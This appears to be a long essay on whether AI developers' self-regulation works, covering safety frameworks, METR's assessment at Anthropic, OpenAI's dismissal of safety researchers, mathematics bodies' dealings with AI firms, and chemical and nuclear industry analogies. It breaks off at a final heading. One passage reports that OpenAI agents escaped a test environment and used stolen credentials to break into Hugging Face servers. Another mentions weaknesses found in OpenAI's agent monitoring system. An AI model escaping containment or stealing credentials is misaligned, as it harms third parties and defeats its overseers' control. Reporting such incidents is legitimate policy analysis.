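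Suppose, with invented numbers, that testers give 60 novices a harmless laboratory task resembling the dangerous one. Three of the 30 who have only tools available in 2021 succeed, compared with 9 of the 30 who can also ask the model. Reasonable people could disagree about whether that is "meaningful" help and, if it is, whether OpenAI would "sufficiently" minimise the risk by adding a filter that blocks most of the dangerous questions. OpenAI decides both questions about its own product, like an author who also reviews and edits their own paper, though California law now also requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish.

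Frameworks still have some value because a company that writes one must decide in advance what would worry it, which makes an awkward test result harder to explain away later. Trial registries serve the same purpose, but a researcher cannot edit the original entry without leaving a trace.

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

At the end of 2025, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy was one of the eight frameworks that set conditions for halting development. In February 2026, Anthropic removed its commitment to pause even if its competitors continued. It could do this by publishing a new version of its own policy.

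The best argument for such a change is about competition. Suppose four companies are each a year away from building a model with some dangerous capability. If the most careful one stops for six months, the capability still arrives in a year, from a company that takes fewer precautions. If all four stop, the world gains six months to prepare. On this view, a careful company does more good by staying at the frontier and pressing for everyone to slow down than by pausing alone. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, did call on the whole industry to slow down, as Brinsa (2026) recalls in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, a commentary on Anthropic's risk reporting.

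The argument against citing competition as a reason to withdraw the promise is that Anthropic already had rivals when it made it. A commitment to pause places no burden on a company until a model comes close to the threshold, so a company that withdraws it before then has enjoyed a reputation for caution without bearing that burden. Every other company can cite competition too, and if each developer waits for the others to stop, none of them will.

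A pause by one company might well achieve little, but that was a reason to make the promise conditional from the start, such as "we will stop if the other leading developers do". Outsiders could then have decided how much to rely on it. In the deterrence condition, the penalty for breaking a promise (S) is small if the company can change the promise first. The company may suffer some embarrassment, which could still matter if it attracts staff and customers partly through its reputation for safety.

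The version of Anthropic's policy that took effect in July 2026 still includes at least one threshold, for AI that speeds up AI research. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarises its two conditions. First, Anthropic observes or expects its models' capabilities improving at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. Second, the speed-up is plausibly due to AI automating that research rather than to, say, more computing power. Within months, this threshold received an unusually thorough outside check.

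### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

In an earlier review, in May 2026, METR (2026) examined the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied on a survey of how its staff used AI. METR objected to the survey's sample size, the framing of its questions, and the coarseness of the answers, and cited its own earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated replies to such surveys.

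In the White House scores, Wang and colleagues gave companies a point if they published safety evaluations. METR read one such evaluation and found that its reasoning was poor. A company could therefore earn the point with a poorly reasoned evaluation.

The terms of METR's reviews were not always reassuring. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could redact any part of their review or veto its publication. Anthropic did neither, and METR changed none of its conclusions. But this review was fairly light, based only on the company's internal risk report, and readers had to trust that a harsher one would also have been published.

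The next assessment went much further. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced on 15 October that a METR team was receiving "employee-like access". The company said it could not publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or was commercially sensitive, but that evaluators could instead see the evidence and publish reasoned conclusions. Anthropic had also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a newer voluntary pledge by companies to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

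Anthropic gave six METR employees equipment and a workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Bot Mutiny's news summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), reports that METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and held about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use its models for free. The team saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, measures of training progress, and forecasts for a future model, according to a passage from the report on this work quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026).

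On 5 November, METR published an estimate that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. METR was quite unsure of this, and would not have been surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3. Its main public evidence was an index that combines many benchmarks into one scale. Scores on the index had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI was causing most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%.

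Other reasonable ways of analysing the same data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR added other developers' models to the calculation, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR said this could be because earlier figures for Anthropic's models were too low, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. If the second explanation is right, 1.4 would understate Anthropic's progress, but a reader cannot tell which is right.

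### The missing evidence

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits most of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to the report, Anthropic could redact any non-public information and did so extensively. METR could freely state its main conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and tell readers which conclusions depended on redacted information. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

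This is a respectable reason, because publishing details of Anthropic's methods could worsen the problem METR was studying if they helped rivals move faster. It is also convenient for Anthropic, because the same details are valuable trade secrets, and outsiders cannot tell how much each motive counted. Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions but thought them acceptable if there would have been no report without them. He also suggested that Congress should ask to see the full version.

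The new terms were still better than the veto. Readers now knew that important evidence was missing, and a table in METR's report listed what METR had seen but could not describe, such as estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Medical journals would reject a trial report written under these terms. But without the arrangement, the public would have had only Anthropic's own account, which turned out to be less candid than it should have been.

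METR disclosed limits on its independence. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer, before METR had reached any conclusion. Bot Mutiny also reports that one team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, and that a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. This seems hard to avoid while companies choose whom to let in, even for an evaluator that takes no money from them.

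### Not yet a factor of two

METR had access to private documents, so it could compare what Anthropic had told the public with what it had written internally. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa describes the private version as less certain. Its central estimate was just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two.

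METR calculated from figures in the private report that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied an acceleration by a factor of 1.97. The public report said "less than two", which slightly understated the pace of progress, and METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative. The difference mattered because the threshold in Anthropic's policy was a doubling. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that the risk of catastrophe from its models in mid-July was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

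METR criticised Anthropic for false precision, a problem familiar to readers of clinical trials, but did not accuse it of hiding a dangerous model. The estimate was 1.97 with a margin of error of several tenths, so nobody could know whether the company had crossed the threshold, yet the public report placed it below. An editor can get one answer from a trial's registration date, but a company that measures its own progress can choose among several defensible methods, only some of which will put it over the threshold.

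Anthropic soon moved closer to METR's position. In the first week of November, it warned in its filing for a stock-market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, read the report and the policy and thought the company had already met it. On 10 November, Anthropic stated in an amended filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones.

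About three months after telling the public that it was below the threshold, Anthropic told investors that it was over it. This sequence suggests, but doesn't prove, that outside scrutiny helped. Investors and securities lawyers were reading the same documents, and a company about to sell shares has strong reasons not to understate a known risk.

### OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers

Evaluators such as METR also depend on a developer's own staff, who know which data exist and how to interpret them. In autumn 2026, OpenAI dismissed three employees who did this sort of work, and the company and the employees disagree about why.

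In July, a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI asked METR to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August. Tomek Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR during the investigation, and his colleague Mikita Balesni also took part. The third researcher, Jasmine Wang, helped lead the company's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

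According to Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026), the *Wall Street Journal* reported on 1 October that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. A week later the three denied misconduct in a public letter to OpenAI's safety committees, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They wrote that they had followed the norms of the time, when the company encouraged staff to consult independent experts. If normal conduct could suddenly become grounds for dismissal, they argued, "everyone at OpenAI is left guessing where the line is".

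Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on a commitment to keep AI systems' reasoning open to monitoring. According to the letter, he removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believes OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of the company's short-term interests.

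OpenAI rejects this account. It responded to the letter with an internal memo and a public statement (Forlini, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026). In the statement, the company described a "breach of trust", said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). The researchers also feared that OpenAI might retreat from a recent safety commitment, but the company denies this (NPR, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026).

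Outsiders cannot settle this, because OpenAI has not said publicly what information the researchers shared or which policy they broke. Both accounts could be partly true. A company working with dangerous technology needs rules about secrets, and someone can break them with the best intentions. But if staff have long ignored a rule with their managers' approval, the company can easily use it as a pretext for removing people who have become inconvenient. COPE's procedures are confidential, so readers have the same difficulty judging its cases, though a complainant to COPE does not usually risk losing a job.

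The dismissals may weaken outside checks even if OpenAI had good grounds for them. Before October, for example, an engineer might have told an evaluator at once whether a monitoring system had ever failed, and offered to find the logs. Now a careful engineer will probably ask a lawyer first, and the evaluator may get a narrower answer two weeks later, or none. The researchers warned of this effect in their letter.

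Losing such checks would matter, because they have found problems at OpenAI. Bot Mutiny describes a three-week exercise in which METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, found weaknesses in the system that monitors OpenAI's internal AI agents. OpenAI says it has fixed the weaknesses that affected systems in use, but METR has not verified this.

The letter's subtitle calls for "clear operating procedures", and OpenAI could adopt these without conceding anything about the dismissals. It could publish rules on what employees may tell an approved evaluator, who decides in doubtful cases, and how employees can appeal. Staff would then know what they could safely disclose, and OpenAI could cite a specific rule if it dismissed someone for breaking it.

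## Can scientific bodies set rules for AI developers?

AI developers have mostly written their own safety promises, but scientific bodies have also tried to set rules for them by asking companies to change how they announce, describe and test their models. Companies generally complied when they wanted something from the body that they couldn't get elsewhere, such as an official grade or a paper in *Nature*. Otherwise, they followed only the advice that suited them.

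### An early announcement at the Olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is an annual contest for secondary-school students. In July 2025, 630 contestants from more than 100 countries met in Australia to work on six problems. Google DeepMind and OpenAI also tested their models on the problems, without internet access or other tools. Both models solved five of the six perfectly and scored 35 points out of 42, according to Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025). That was enough for a gold medal, which 67 students won.

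Google had entered officially, so the IMO's own experts graded its answers. OpenAI, which had not entered, ran the test itself, had former medallists grade the answers, and announced the result on Saturday 19 July, two days before Google.

The IMO's organisers had asked AI companies to wait before announcing their results so that the students could enjoy their success first, but people disagree about how long the companies were supposed to wait. *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Willison, 2025) collects statements from both sides. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, wrote that the IMO's board had originally asked all AI labs to wait until independent experts had verified the results and the students had received their acclaim. Noam Brown of OpenAI wrote that a board member had asked the company to wait until after the award ceremony,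 and that nobody had asked it to wait longer. He said OpenAI made its announcement at about 6 p.m. in eastern Australia, after the ceremony had ended. According to a third version, which spread second-hand on social media, the organisers had asked for a full week after the closing ceremony, and OpenAI made its announcement before the ceremony ended.

Hassabis and Brown could both be right. Brown described a conversation with one board member, while Hassabis described a request from the whole board, which may have reached only the companies that took part officially. OpenAI was not among them. Brown said the IMO had invited OpenAI two months earlier to a version of the contest in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check proofs. OpenAI declined because it was working on reasoning in ordinary language, and he said nobody offered it a version in ordinary language. Neither man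 quoted a written request. The IMO could have avoided the dispute by publishing its request beforehand, with a date and time.

The organisers could withhold only the official grade. They couldn't stop anyone from testing a model on the problems, which become public once the students have sat the exam. Google wanted the grade, and Hassabis announced the result after the IMO had given permission. A Google researcher told Axios that the company had waited out of respect for the students, which may well be true, but Google also had a practical reason not to annoy the people marking its answers. OpenAI had no grade to lose. It lost some goodwill, since one of the IMO's coordinators reported that colleagues found the announcement rude, but it also got two days of headlines to itself.

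### The Leiden Declaration

In May 2026, OpenAI announced that AI had solved the unit distance problem, a famous question in geometry. Sloman (2026) reports in *Mathematicians sign declaration to rein in AI use* that journal editors were already receiving more AI-written proofs than they could check.

On 2 June, sixteen mathematicians and other scholars published the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany, Chavarri Villarello and colleagues, 2026). It grew out of a conference in Leiden the previous September with about 60 participants from ten countries. Co-author Rodrigo Ochigame, an anthropologist, told Sloman that he had never seen so much debate over such a short text. The International Mathematical Union (IMU), the leading global organisation in the field, endorsed the declaration, and more than 2,600 people have signed it.

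Most of the Declaration is about what mathematicians and their institutions should do. It says researchers should disclose the tools they use, remain responsible for correctness, and try to credit the sources an AI tool has drawn on. It also says professional organisations should insist on peer-reviewed publication, with press releases and blog posts as a supplement. Companies often do the reverse. Sloman gives the example of Google DeepMind's AlphaProof system. The company announced in 2024 that AlphaProof had solved three difficult competition problems, but took more than a year to publish the methods in a peer-reviewed journal.

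The Declaration acknowledges that mathematicians have a recognised place in universities and public policy but "no comparable role in the corporate decision-making" that increasingly affects their subject. Its recommendations for commercial AI therefore concern joint projects. It recommends that mathematicians and companies who work together meet the standards mathematicians expect of each other, and that companies let employees and contributors speak openly about corporate policy.

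The Declaration advises mathematicians to consider a developer's conduct when choosing tools, and their choices are the only pressure on a company that ignores the Declaration's recommendations. This pressure is much weaker than medical editors' refusal to publish unregistered trials, which worked because drug companies needed to publish in their journals. Mathematicians are a tiny share of OpenAI's customers, and each chooses tools individually. In August, OpenAI released another ten results on its own website, in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*.

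### OpenAI asks for advice

On 28 August OpenAI began training a new internal model. According to OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, by 21 September the model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow and carries a million-dollar prize, along with more than 100 other long-standing problems.

Mathematicians responded with an open letter, "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics", warning that the industry's rush to solve problems threatened the purpose of mathematical research. It was signed by more than two dozen winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). Nearly 8,000 mathematicians had endorsed it by late September.

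OpenAI then approached several mathematicians about setting up an external advisory board. They preferred to form an independent group, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), and OpenAI agreed. Its nine members include Timothy Gowers, Edward Witten and Ulrike Tillmann, a vice president of the IMU. The members take no payment, offer advice to any AI company with a large effect on mathematics, and publish their recommendations. The group has no power over what a company decides.

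One member, Hairer (2026), wrote in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI* that companies had been releasing major results on their own websites with "abject levels of scholarship". He argued that mathematicians could hardly complain afterwards if they refused to say how to do better when asked. He joined even though he conceded that the labs could ignore the group and expected them to use whatever it said for publicity.

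Jerome Buzzi, who commented on his post, doubted that the companies lacked advice. He wrote that they could easily have hired academic mathematicians to teach them academic standards if they had been at all interested. This is a good point about motives, but employees would have had less freedom to publish their advice, and publication lets outsiders compare the advice with what OpenAI did next.

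AGMAI asked mathematicians how a company should release AI-generated mathematics and received more than 600 replies. *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), published on 29 September, reports that "a clear plurality of respondents" supported its conclusions. A plurality can be less than half, and the respondents were self-selected. Still, few trade associations consult non-members before writing rules for their members.

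### The recommendations and the release

The document opens with a request that companies stop testing advanced mathematical problems on proprietary models. The rest sets out what companies should do if they continue. A mathematician who fully understands a result should post a preprint, submit it to a journal and give talks about it, as usual. A longer list of steps applies to results that nobody yet understands.

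A week later, on 6 October, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts on 372 problems. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* said the company had consulted the group and "drawn on" its advice. The table compares the main recommendations with the release. Some details come from *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), an analysis published four days later.

| The group's recommendation | What OpenAI did |
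|---|---|
| Stop testing advanced problems on proprietary models | Declined |
| Search the literature for related ideas, credit them, and write each proof up like a normal paper | Published manuscripts, and promised better citations and exposition in future releases |
| Use a scholarly repository that no AI company controls, with permanent identifiers and a record of changes | Used its own GitHub repository, with procedures for revisions and citations, and said it was exploring community-hosted alternatives |
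| For each result, publish the model's name, the prompts, a summary of its reasoning, the time taken and the cost | Published prompts and reasoning summaries for ten results, and an average for computing effort |
| Formalise proofs as far as possible, so that a computer can check them | Supplied complete Lean proofs for 42% and promised more |
| For a large batch, report how many comparable problems the model failed to solve | Reported that it had tried about 4,000 problems |
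| Fund work to help people understand the results, and let established non-profits distribute the money | Promised to fund workshops, conferences and special programmes, with details to follow |

OpenAI did best on the items that required the least of it. Before the group existed, OpenAI had already supplied a Lean proof for each of the ten August results, so the group can't take much credit for the Lean proofs in October. These proofs are still valuable because Lean guarantees that a proof establishes the formal statement, which leaves a person to check only that the statement matches the original problem. For the most celebrated result in the release, that statement is nine lines long.

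The number of attempts was also useful. OpenAI had earlier announced a success rate of 45%, but 372 problems out of 4,000 is about 9%, and that includes partial results. Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI claimed full solutions to 63% of the 372, or roughly 234 problems, which is about 6% of those it tried. Both rates could be correct, since the earlier set of problems may have been easier or smaller. But a reader who knew only the 45% rate would have had a very different idea of what the model could do, which is why the group asked companies to count their failures.

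OpenAI disclosed far less about the model's methods than the group wanted, giving prompts and reasoning for ten results rather than all of them. It said that the average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. But according to Leech and colleagues, the same celebrated result did not come from the standard procedure and probably took far more. That is the result whose computing requirements other mathematicians would most like to know.

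OpenAI's choice of repository is easier to excuse. Few scholarly servers could have taken 722 manuscripts in a week. Under arXiv's cap of two papers a month, one person would have needed 30 years to submit them all. The group had also asked for results to come out "as soon as possible", so a long search for a better repository would have gone against another of its recommendations. But OpenAI could have deposited copies with an independent archive at the same time.

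### Three papers withdrawn

OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day of their release, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). A sign error had invalidated an argument in one, and two others relied on the same construction, according to a Chinese news report, 金融界's *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文，陶哲轩转载“停止与OpenAI合作”倡议* (2026). OpenAI published an explanation of the flaw in each paper and revised fourteen more, repairing proofs, correcting statements and clarifying assumptions.

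Three failures out of 722 is a low rate, and fourteen repairs are normal for research at this level. OpenAI also acted much faster than the Elsevier journal, which took years in the Sato case. No editor made OpenAI act, but the mistake was definite and public, and a company that wants credit for its mathematics looks worse if it defends a wrong sign.

The withdrawals also show why the group wanted a record of changes. Many of the papers depend on others in the same release. For example, a paper on Hilbert's tenth problem, which asks whether an algorithm can decide if an equation has solutions, uses two other new papers in its treatment of solutions in fractions. Anyone who builds on such a paper needs to know at once if a paper it depends on changes. A GitHub repository can keep that record, but OpenAI controls the repository and could delete it.

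### OpenAI keeps testing

OpenAI refused to stop, writing that it must keep evaluating its internal models on mathematics and other sciences to develop tools that advance those fields. It also said it was working to release the model responsibly.

This argument has some merit. A company should know what a model can do before it gives the public access, and unsolved problems make a good test because the answers can't have been in the training data. But a few dozen problems, rather than 4,000, would have been enough to show OpenAI that its model was very good at mathematics, and would have left mathematicians with far less to absorb at once.

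The Association for Human Mathematics (AHM, 2026), a voluntary organisation of mathematicians, rejected the whole exercise the next day, writing that "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done." It called the release of more than 700 files a show of power rather than scholarship, and accused OpenAI of claiming legitimacy from the advisory group while ignoring the group's central premise. It urged mathematicians to stop working with the company. Terence Tao, another Fields medallist, reposted the statement, according to 金融界.

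The association is right that OpenAI used the group's name and refused its first request, but "central premise" is too strong. The group said it wrote its advice for a world where companies were already testing problems this way, and most of its document would be pointless if they stopped. It's fairer to say that OpenAI rejected the request that would have changed its research and accepted some of the advice on how to present the results.

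A boycott by mathematicians would also have limited effect. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that, according to the company, most results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. OpenAI would still want mathematicians to explain which results matter and help people trust the results, but it can produce the proofs without mathematicians.

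Many mathematicians would not join a boycott anyway, because they were delighted with the results. The result that caused the most excitement concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The Riemann hypothesis places all the interesting zeros on a single line, where the real part is 1/2. Mathematicians had known only that these zeros lie in the strip where the real part is between 0 and 1, and not in a thin sliver at either edge. The new paper rules out zeros above 7/8 and, by symmetry, below 1/8, which removes a quarter of the strip. Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University wrote that a human who had done this would have earned "an instant Fields Medal".

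The Straits Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’: Mathematics reels after new OpenAI release* (2026) described a profession split between excitement and alarm, especially about peer review and the value of graduate study. Two weeks after the release, 32 mathematicians from universities, government and industry met at Harvard. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) recommended lasting partnerships with AI companies, "guided by the mathematics community". This came within a month of one organisation's call for mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI. When opinion is this divided, a developer can usually find a respected mathematician who supports what it already plans to do.

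### *Nature* waives its rule for AlphaFold 3

Mathematicians had little that OpenAI needed. *Nature* was in a stronger position with Google DeepMind in 2024, because the company wanted the journal to publish its paper on AlphaFold 3, which predicts how proteins fit together with other molecules such as DNA and possible drugs. *Nature* normally expects authors to make the code behind their main claims available so that readers can check and extend the work.

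Nature published the AlphaFold 3 paper on 8 May 2024 without the code. Readers got pseudocode (an outline of the algorithm that a computer cannot run) and a website that allowed a limited number of non-commercial predictions a day. Google DeepMind had released the code for the previous version in 2021, but this time a sister company, Isomorphic Labs, was using the model to develop drugs.

More than a thousand scientists eventually signed an open letter of protest to the journal. One of its organisers, Roland Dunbrack, had reviewed the paper and asked for the code without success. *Nature* defended the exception in an editorial, arguing that private companies fund much of the world's research and that some of that work might never go through peer review if the journal insisted on full openness.

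This risk is real, but a journal can't enforce a rule without accepting it, as the medical editors did when they insisted on trial registration. When a journal makes an exception for an important paper from a famous company, other companies also learn that they can negotiate. That problem probably seemed less serious to *Nature*'s editors at the time, because a rival journal would gladly have taken the paper if they had refused it.

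The protest led to the model's release, which the review had not secured. Within days of publication, Google DeepMind promised to release the model for academic use within six months, and it did so on 11 November 2024. Academics could download the code and apply for the model's weights, but could not use them commercially. The company may have had other reasons to keep its promise. Several groups had announced their own versions over the summer and autumn, so keeping the model secret was becoming less valuable.

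### Eight referees for DeepSeek-R1

The Chinese company DeepSeek had a different experience with the same journal. It released the weights of its reasoning model R1 and a preprint in January 2025, then submitted the paper to *Nature*, which sent it to eight referees and published it that September. The journal presented R1 as the first major large language model to go through peer review.

Some referees complained that the paper contained too little about safety, so DeepSeek added a safety evaluation that compared R1 with rival models. In response to the reviews, it also gave more detail about the training data and toned down language that made the model sound human. Referees asked about a widespread suspicion that R1 had learned from the output of OpenAI's models. DeepSeek replied that R1 had not copied the reasoning of OpenAI's models, but that its base model had been trained on web pages,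 some of which could contain text written by other companies' models. *Nature* published the referees' reports and DeepSeek's replies with the paper.

DeepSeek did not have to do any of this. Millions of people were already using its model, and it could have left the preprint as it was. But it was a young company that many Western researchers distrusted, so it had more to gain from *Nature*'s approval than Google DeepMind did, and less power to ask for an exception. The additions also took little work, since most of them described things DeepSeek had already done or could test quickly.

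The timing limited what the referees could achieve. If the safety tests had shown that R1 was dangerous, the referees could have made DeepSeek say so in the paper, but nobody could have recalled the copies that people had downloaded since January. A journal that reviews an AI model eight months after release can check how the developer describes it but can't decide whether the public should have it, whereas a drug company has to finish its trials before it can get a licence.

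### Impact statements at NeurIPS

In 2020, the machine-learning conference NeurIPS made a broader attempt by requiring every paper to include a statement of the work's possible good and bad effects on society. The rule applied to authors, but many worked for AI companies, which valued NeurIPS papers for recruiting researchers and building a reputation.

Authors formally complied with the NeurIPS 2020 requirement to include a broader impact statement, though they could declare that it did not apply to their paper. Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021) read a sample of the statements and found that authors discussed subjects such as bias, privacy, jobs and the environment, but varied widely in how detailed and certain they were. Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2022) collected the statements from all of the conference's papers and concluded that authors had needed better incentives and clearer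 guidance.

This is roughly what the deterrence condition predicts. A missing statement is easy to spot, so p is high for that offence. But hardly anyone can prove that a theorist should have foreseen a harmful use, so a vague statement carried almost no risk, while a thoughtful one took time to write and might give a reviewer something to object to.

NeurIPS dropped the separate statement in 2021 and replaced it with a checklist on which authors state, among other things, whether they have discussed possible negative effects. They may answer no. The conference later decided to desk reject papers that left the checklist out. This was again a rule that chairs can enforce at a glance, even though an author can satisfy it without much thought.

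The rule covered OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3, a forerunner of ChatGPT. The paper discussed misuse and bias, and it won a best-paper award at the conference. OpenAI might have included that discussion anyway, since it had already raised concerns publicly about misuse of its previous model. But when it released the much more capable GPT-4 in March 2023, it published a technical report on its own website and withheld the model's size, training data and methods, citing competition and safety. By then OpenAI could get all the attention it wanted without a conference, so no conference could make it disclose more.

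### When did developers comply?

In these cases, a company did what a scientific body asked when it wanted something the body was prepared to withhold. Google waited for the Olympiad's grade, and DeepSeek answered its referees. *Nature* could also have withheld something Google DeepMind wanted in 2024, but its editors chose not to. OpenAI wanted nothing from the Olympiad. It wanted the advisory group's approval, or at least to appear to have asked, and the group had set no conditions on either.

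This explanation is a little too convenient, because it is easy to decide afterwards that a company that complied must have wanted something. Google may have cared about the students, and OpenAI followed several of the advisory group's recommendations without any threat. There are too few cases to tell these motives apart. But the companies mostly made easy concessions, such as a two-day wait, extra pages in a paper, or a count of failed attempts. OpenAI turned down the request to stop testing unsolved problems, which would have changed what it did in its own laboratory.

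Scientific bodies could get more from developers by creating something else that developers want. In spring 2026, one group of mathematicians did this by testing AI systems on new research problems. It invited companies and academic teams to take part, chose four systems with transparency in mind, including OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, and oversaw the testing and grading itself. An independent grade on new problems is worth more to a company than a score it gives itself, so the organisers can attach conditions to it. The advisory group could do something similar with few resources by publishing a scorecard for each release that shows how much of its advice the company followed. Companies could still claim to have drawn on the advice, but readers could check how far they had followed it.

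## Does self-regulation need the law behind it?

OpenAI could turn down the mathematicians' main request because they controlled nothing it needed. A government can forbid something even when the company needs nothing from it, so self-regulation may work better when a regulator is ready to step in. Two American industries offer some evidence. In 1989 chemical companies adopted a safety code that nobody enforced. Nuclear power companies set up their own inspectors in 1979, and a federal agency could shut their plants.

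### A code without penalties

The chemical industry wrote its code because the public had turned against it. In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. By 1990 only 14% of the American public viewed the industry favourably, down from 30% ten years earlier. Polls showed most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another, so careful companies suffered for the accidents of careless ones.

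The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the main US trade association, responded with a programme called Responsible Care, which every member had to adopt. It had ten principles and six codes, with more than 100 management practices. The codes required certain practices but did not set performance targets. For example, members had to keep reducing their waste, but each chose its own target, and a company could have complied by using less office paper. Chief executives signed an annual self-assessment that no outsider had to check. One of the association's board members described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and it had never expelled a member for falling short.

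*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) tested whether joining Responsible Care led companies to pollute less. The study could use government data instead of the companies' self-assessments, because US factories above a certain size have had to report their releases of toxic chemicals to the government since 1987. It covered 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies between 1987 and 1996. Of these companies, 130 took part in Responsible Care in 1990 and 160 in 1996.

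King and Lenox adjusted the pollution figures in two ways, because a simple total of pounds released would have been misleading. They weighted each chemical by how small a spill triggers an emergency response. The threshold is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much. They also estimated how much pollution to expect from each plant, given its size and branch of the industry, and scored the plant by how far its pollution was above or below that estimate.

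Companies in Responsible Care tended to be larger and better known than non-members, and to pollute more than expected for their size and branch of the industry. In the main analysis, they improved more slowly than non-members. The industry's weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period, so a member could truthfully advertise large reductions even though non-members were improving faster.

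The evidence that the programme made members worse is weak. When King and Lenox compared each company only with itself, the difference was no longer statistically significant. That test relies on only the few companies that joined or left after 1990, so it could easily miss a real effect. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully, which would make them look dirtier, and the study did not measure accidents or emergency planning. But none of the analyses found that members improved faster, which was what the programme promised.

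The programme later became stricter. In *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), an industry representative told the Duke Chronicle that a new management system had replaced the old codes, and that members now had to follow a security programme with outside verification. According to a federal report cited in the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King and Lenox's research contributed directly to the reform. They could do that research only because a law had made every plant report its emissions, including plants whose owners had never joined the programme.

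### How nuclear operators police each other

US nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Like the chemical companies, they shared a reputation, and another accident could have turned the public against every reactor in the country. But they gave their institute much more power.

INPO sends teams to inspect each plant, and chief executives learn how their plants compare with the others. An executive whose plant does badly has to face peers whose own businesses could suffer if that plant has an accident. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, describes another source of pressure. Many operators insure their plants through Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual owned by the companies it insures. The mutual requires its members to belong to INPO and uses INPO's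 inspections to help set their premiums, so a badly run plant costs its owner more to insure even if it never has an accident.

INPO's last resort is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal agency that licenses reactors. INPO has twice given the agency its assessment of a plant, according to King and Lenox, and in one case the agency ordered a shutdown. INPO rarely needs to do this because operators know it could, which gives them good reason to listen to its inspectors.

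King and Lenox cite a 1994 study in which Joseph Rees judged INPO highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents. It is hard to say how much credit INPO deserves, because the government also tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island. Still, the contrast with Responsible Care suggests that shared embarrassment is not enough, since both industries faced it but only the nuclear operators had independent inspections and a real penalty.

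### Would it work for AI?

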